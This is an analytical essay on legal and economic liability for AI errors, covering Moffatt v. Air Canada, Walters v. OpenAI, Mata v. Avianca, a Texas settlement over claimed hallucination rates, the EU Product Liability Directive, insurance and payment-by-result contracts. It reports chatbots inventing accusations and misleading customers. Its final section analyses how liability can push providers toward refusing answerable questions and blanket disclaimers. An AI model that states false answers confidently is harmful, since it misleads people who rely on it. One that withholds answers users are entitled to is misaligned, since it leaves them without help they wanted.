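Liability can make a provider pay for an error even if no customer leaves. Suppose a provider had to reimburse all losses of the buyer in the earlier example, who gains $10 by acting on a right answer and loses $40 by acting on a wrong one. If an answer had a 70% chance of being right, the provider would pay out $12 on average, but the buyer would pay at most $7 for the answer, which is her average gain when her losses are covered. At 80%, both amounts would be $8. The provider could therefore profit only from answers with a more than 80% chance of being right. The buyer would use the same threshold for acting on an answer if she knew the true odds and bore her own losses.

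If buyers always knew the odds of an error, it would hardly matter who bore the loss, because they would pay less for a product they expected to cost them money. But when a product is overconfident, buyers underestimate that cost. A buyer who believes a stated confidence of 90% expects errors to cost her $4 per answer when they actually cost $12. Liability makes the provider bear the $8 she didn't expect.

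In practice, much of the loss never reaches the provider. Many harms are too small to sue over or too hard to trace, and the earlier inequality counts liability only for errors that somebody traces. The provider may also have disclaimed responsibility, or the deployer, the business that offers the AI product to its own customers, may have to pay instead.

### The airline that paid for its chatbot

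In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the chatbot, a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, flew, and then asked the airline to refund the difference.

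In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over what its chatbot told a customer. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot told people, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission". He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a company's website against another. The airline tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so a deployer that produced suitable terms might have won.

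Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision came 15 months after the chatbot's answer. It doesn't mention who supplied the chatbot or what technology it used. Any supplier would have shared the cost only if its contract with the airline required it.

Such small sums do little to deter companies unless most victims file claims. If the chatbot had misled 100 passengers in the same way and only one had gone to the tribunal, the airline would have collected about C$65,000 in extra fares and paid back C$812. But one complaint can help other customers too. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

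### A warning that applied to every answer

Some AI errors hurt people who don't use the product and therefore can't respond by cancelling a subscription. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

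*One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) sets out the court's three independent reasons for its decision. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no recoverable damages. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, had seen repeated warnings about it, and worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

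Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a product it knew would hallucinate. The court replied that this reasoning would make the company liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Walters also offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently.

The warnings matter most for calibration because OpenAI's general warning applied equally to ChatGPT's most and least reliable answers. If a warning like that is enough to defeat a claim, the provider has no legal reason to express more doubt about the less reliable answers. Goldman notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that defamation suits of this kind would then be pointless.

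A more optimistic commentary from AEI, a US think tank, argues that other AI companies have a reason to reduce hallucinations, since OpenAI won partly because it had worked to do so. That seems right, but the court compared OpenAI with its industry, and Goldman points out that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry's standard.

*Walters* was a weak case, and other courts may not follow it. Tedone expects that as people rely on AI at work, it will become harder to defend the assumption that readers doubt a chatbot. In July 2026 she still considered *Walters* one of the most significant rulings on AI and defamation, and thought clear trends might take time to emerge. The British Columbia tribunal had already taken a different view of what users should verify, but it was deciding a customer's claim against a company, not a third party's defamation claim. Its decision also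 doesn't mention any warning about the chatbot's accuracy.

### Fines for lawyers

When lawyers file citations invented by AI, courts punish the lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT made up. OpenAI wasn't a party and paid nothing.

Economists who study law often recommend placing a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, and her profession requires her to, whereas a grieving passenger can't easily check an airline's refund policy. By that test, the decisions in *Mata* and *Moffatt* both placed the loss on the right party.

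Fines on users can also put pressure on providers. Suppose a law firm expects one filing in 1,000 to contain a false citation that it fails to catch, at an average cost of $50,000 in fines and lost business. It should be willing to pay up to $50 per filing for a tool that prevents these errors, or somewhat less for one that reliably marks which citations need checking. But a firm that trusts its current tool too much will estimate the risk at far below one in 1,000, so it will be willing to pay little for either improvement.

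The public tracker mentioned earlier lists more than 2,200 court matters involving AI hallucinations, so fines have not stopped them. That count doesn't show whether lawyers have become more careful, because more lawyers now use AI.

### Claims about accuracy

Consumer protection law can deal with overclaiming before anyone gets hurt. Pieces Technologies sells hospitals AI software that summarises patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024). Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that Texas concluded this rate was probably inaccurate, and that the company also promised to write notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to".

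A company would find it very hard to show that severe hallucinations occur less than once in 100,000 notes. To be 95% confident, it would have to check about 300,000 notes and find no severe hallucinations. If it found even one, it would have to check many more.

The September 2024 settlement requires Pieces to explain what any accuracy figure in its advertising means and how it calculated the figure. According to Kelley Drye, Pieces may instead have an outside auditor substantiate its claims. Pieces must also tell customers about potentially harmful uses of its products. The company paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that its hallucination rate was accurate, that the agreement expires after five years, and that the state can end it after one.

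This kind of enforcement avoids the hardest part of a damages claim. Texas didn't need to find an injured patient or trace the injury to a sentence in a note. It only had to compare the company's claims with what the company could support, much like a calibration test. But the test applies to the provider's advertising, so a product can still sound too sure in individual answers. When there is no fine, a provider also risks little by exaggerating until a regulator objects, as the FTC did to Workado's "98 percent" claim.

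### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products even if they were careful, and it counts software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (9 December in the original text, before a correction in May 2026). Older products stay under the old rules, so courts may have to decide when a new model behind an existing chatbot makes it a new product.

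The Directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain kinds of harm.

| What goes wrong | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| An AI product's error injures a patient | Yes, if the product is defective |
| A user suffers medically recognised psychological harm | Yes, if the product is defective |
| An AI agent destroys someone's family photos | Yes, if the product is defective and recovery isn't free |
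| An AI agent destroys a company's files | No |
| A chatbot misquotes a fare, or an investment fails | No, because the victim has only lost money |

Most losses in this field are in the bottom rows. The Directive would not cover Moffatt's fare, a law firm's fine or a failed retirement plan, though victims can still sue under national contract or negligence law.

Even when someone is injured, a provider might argue that its product only supplied information. The recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the EU Directive, exclude information from the definition of a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose resembles that column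 because it gives bad advice, but it also resembles faulty software because the program itself produced the advice. The Directive doesn't settle which comparison courts should use, and the choice matters a great deal to firms that sell answers.

Where the Directive does apply, it treats warnings very differently from the Georgia court. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and the recitals state that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must also consider how the manufacturer presents the product. A provider that advertises its medical chatbot as almost never wrong may therefore raise the standard the chatbot has to meet, so overclaiming would add to the provider's liability.

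Marking specific answers as doubtful might still help the provider. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, and a user who acted on an answer marked as doubtful looks more at fault than one who ignored a notice that appears under every answer. This is only a guess about how courts will reason, but if it is right, providers would have a reason to prefer calibrated wording to blanket disclaimers.

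### Proving the defect

A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is on the provider's servers. Under the Directive, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the provider fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

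The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive technical difficulty in proving them. According to DataGuidance, claimants don't have to describe how an AI system works to show this difficulty. The provider can then try to rebut the presumption.

These rules should raise the chance that somebody traces an error to its source. They could also discourage providers from testing calibration internally, since a test showing that a medical product was 20 points overconfident would be valuable evidence for an injured patient. The Directive partly counters this by letting manufacturers escape liability only if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Overconfidence would rarely qualify, because anyone with enough questions and answers can measure it.

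The Directive also makes it harder to leave the deployer with all the liability. A company that sells an AI product under its own name counts as the manufacturer, but the maker of a defective component is liable too, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the victim. Such direct liability would strengthen the weak incentive that AI developers had in Tsoy's model, at least for injuries.

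Victims must sue within three years of learning about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Their right to sue generally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A provider can therefore still be liable for harm that is discovered years later.

### Which countries are ready

The Directive binds companies only once a member state has written it into national law, which all 27 must do by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress, including Spain and Portugal.

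Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the law was officially published on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). As of 4 December, Austria had finished consulting on a ministry's draft, but its government had not put a bill to parliament. Several other countries will probably miss the deadline too.

The national laws will differ in places. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that are keeping the defence for defects nobody could have discovered, while Finland's draft omits it. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden may also make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions.

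A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have dealt with other claims against AI companies, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament who wants new legislation. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were split on the idea in October.

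### Insurers

Insurance could make providers pay for errors sooner. A provider may not worry about a lawsuit five years away, but an insurer that expects the lawsuit will charge for it this year. If each wrong answer leads to $40 in claims, insuring a product that is wrong 5% of the time costs at least $2 per answer, and one that is wrong 10% of the time costs at least $4. A provider that halved its error rate would save money at the next renewal.

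Insurance would weaken the effect of liability if the insurer couldn't tell the two products apart. If it insured equal numbers of each, it would have to charge everyone about $3, which is $1 too much for the more careful providers and $1 too little for the less careful ones. The more careful providers might then drop their cover.

Some insurers are avoiding AI risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. AI is hard to insure partly because thousands of businesses may use the same model, so a single fault could lead to thousands of claims at once, whereas house fires mostly happen independently. A company whose policy excludes AI bears those losses itself, which gives it a strong reason to be careful if it has assets to lose, but a start-up with little money can go bankrupt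 and leave its victims unpaid.

Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has backed the performance guarantees that AI companies give their customers. It examines the AI system first. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London insurance market that pays if an AI product's performance falls below its original level. In Armilla's example, a chatbot goes from giving correct information 95% of the time to 85%.

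Policies like these give providers a reason to have their accuracy measured, but not necessarily their calibration. If a chatbot was right 95% of the time when the policy began and still is, it has not deteriorated, even if it states every answer as a certainty. A consistently overconfident product could therefore be cheap to insure. To change that, an insurer would have to record how sure the product sounded when it was wrong. It is also unclear how much a good test result lowers the premium, because these policies are individually priced.

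The Directive may increase demand for such cover. Reed Smith advises companies to check their policies, including the exclusions, against the Directive's wider scope. The European Commission must report by December 2030 on how the Directive is working, including whether product liability insurance is available.

### Guarantees and payment by result

A guarantee can shift the cost of errors to the provider without a lawsuit. Suppose a provider promises $40 for every wrong answer. This costs it an average of $2 per answer if the product is wrong 5% of the time and $12 if it is wrong 30% of the time. The less reliable provider can't afford to match the offer, so even buyers who can't test the products can learn something about their reliability from who offers the guarantee.

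Software contracts commonly exclude indirect losses and limit the provider's liability to roughly what the customer paid over the past year. Someone who pays $240 a year and loses $50,000 by acting on a wrong answer would recover less than 0.5% of the loss. AI agents that handle money raise the same problem. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers with the losses its AI agent causes, and because these losses are purely financial, the Product Liability Directive won't cover them.

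Payment by result, as in the earlier auctions for programming tasks, is a partial guarantee. If the work fails, the provider loses its fee and its running costs, but these may be far less than the buyer's loss. If an attempt costs 10 cents and a success earns $1, the provider gains on average by trying any task with more than a 10% chance of success. If the buyer wants it to decline tasks with less than an 80% chance, the contract would also need a penalty of $3.50 for each failure.

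The contract also has to define success. Intercom, which sells a customer service agent called Fin, has charged 99 cents for each conversation that Fin resolves. It has counted a conversation as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help. Moffatt got a clear answer from Air Canada's chatbot and then booked a flight, so the airline would have owed the fee under that definition. It would have owed nothing if the chatbot had hedged and sent Moffatt to a human employee. If the buyer pays before anyone can tell whether the answer was right, payment by result can reward overconfidence more than a flat subscription does.

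### Caution as a defence

Critics of liability worry that it makes providers defensive, so that they refuse difficult questions or attach warnings to everything. The arithmetic partly supports them. A provider that charges $1 per answer and pays for its errors breaks even only on answers above a certain chance of being right:

| Liability per wrong answer | Lowest chance of being right at which answering pays |
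|---|---|
| $2 | 50% |
| $5 | 80% |
| $40 | 97.5% |

The buyer who loses $40 on a wrong answer wants to see every answer with confidence above 80%. Full liability would make the provider withhold many of these answers, because it bears the whole loss but collects only $1 of the benefit. It could charge up to $8 to cover the loss, as in the first example, but not if the product has to be free or very cheap. With a $1 fee, a liability of $5 per wrong answer would set the threshold at 80%, but the buyer would then bear $35 of each loss.

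The best-known evidence of defensive behaviour comes from doctors. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 specialists in Pennsylvania for *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment*. About 93% said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering unnecessary tests. In the previous three years, 42% had restricted their work, in some cases by dropping risky procedures or avoiding patients with complicated problems, which is much like abstention. The doctors were reporting their own behaviour during a political fight over malpractice costs, so they may have exaggerated.

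Frakes and Gruber (2019) found a smaller effect in *Defensive Medicine*. Active-duty US service members had no right to sue over treatment in military hospitals, but their families did. Hospital spending was about 5% lower for patients who couldn't sue, and their measured health outcomes were no worse. Liability seems to have made doctors somewhat more cautious without making patients much safer. It may work better on AI providers, which can measure their error rates over millions of answers, whereas a doctor sees too few similar cases to learn much from a lawsuit.

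AI providers also have a cheaper defence than doctors do, because a standard warning costs almost nothing and loses few sales. So whether liability leads to blanket disclaimers depends largely on whether other courts accept them as readily as the *Walters* court did.

A contract can avoid the problem by charging the provider for both overconfidence and underconfidence. Suppose the provider pays the buyer $10 times the Brier score of each answer. If the product is right 70% of the time, the provider pays an average of $2.10 per answer when the product states 70% confidence, and $2.50 when it overstates its confidence at 90% or understates it at 50%. The buyer's fee must be at least $2.10 per answer, or the provider would do better not to answer. Both sides also have to agree on which answers were right.
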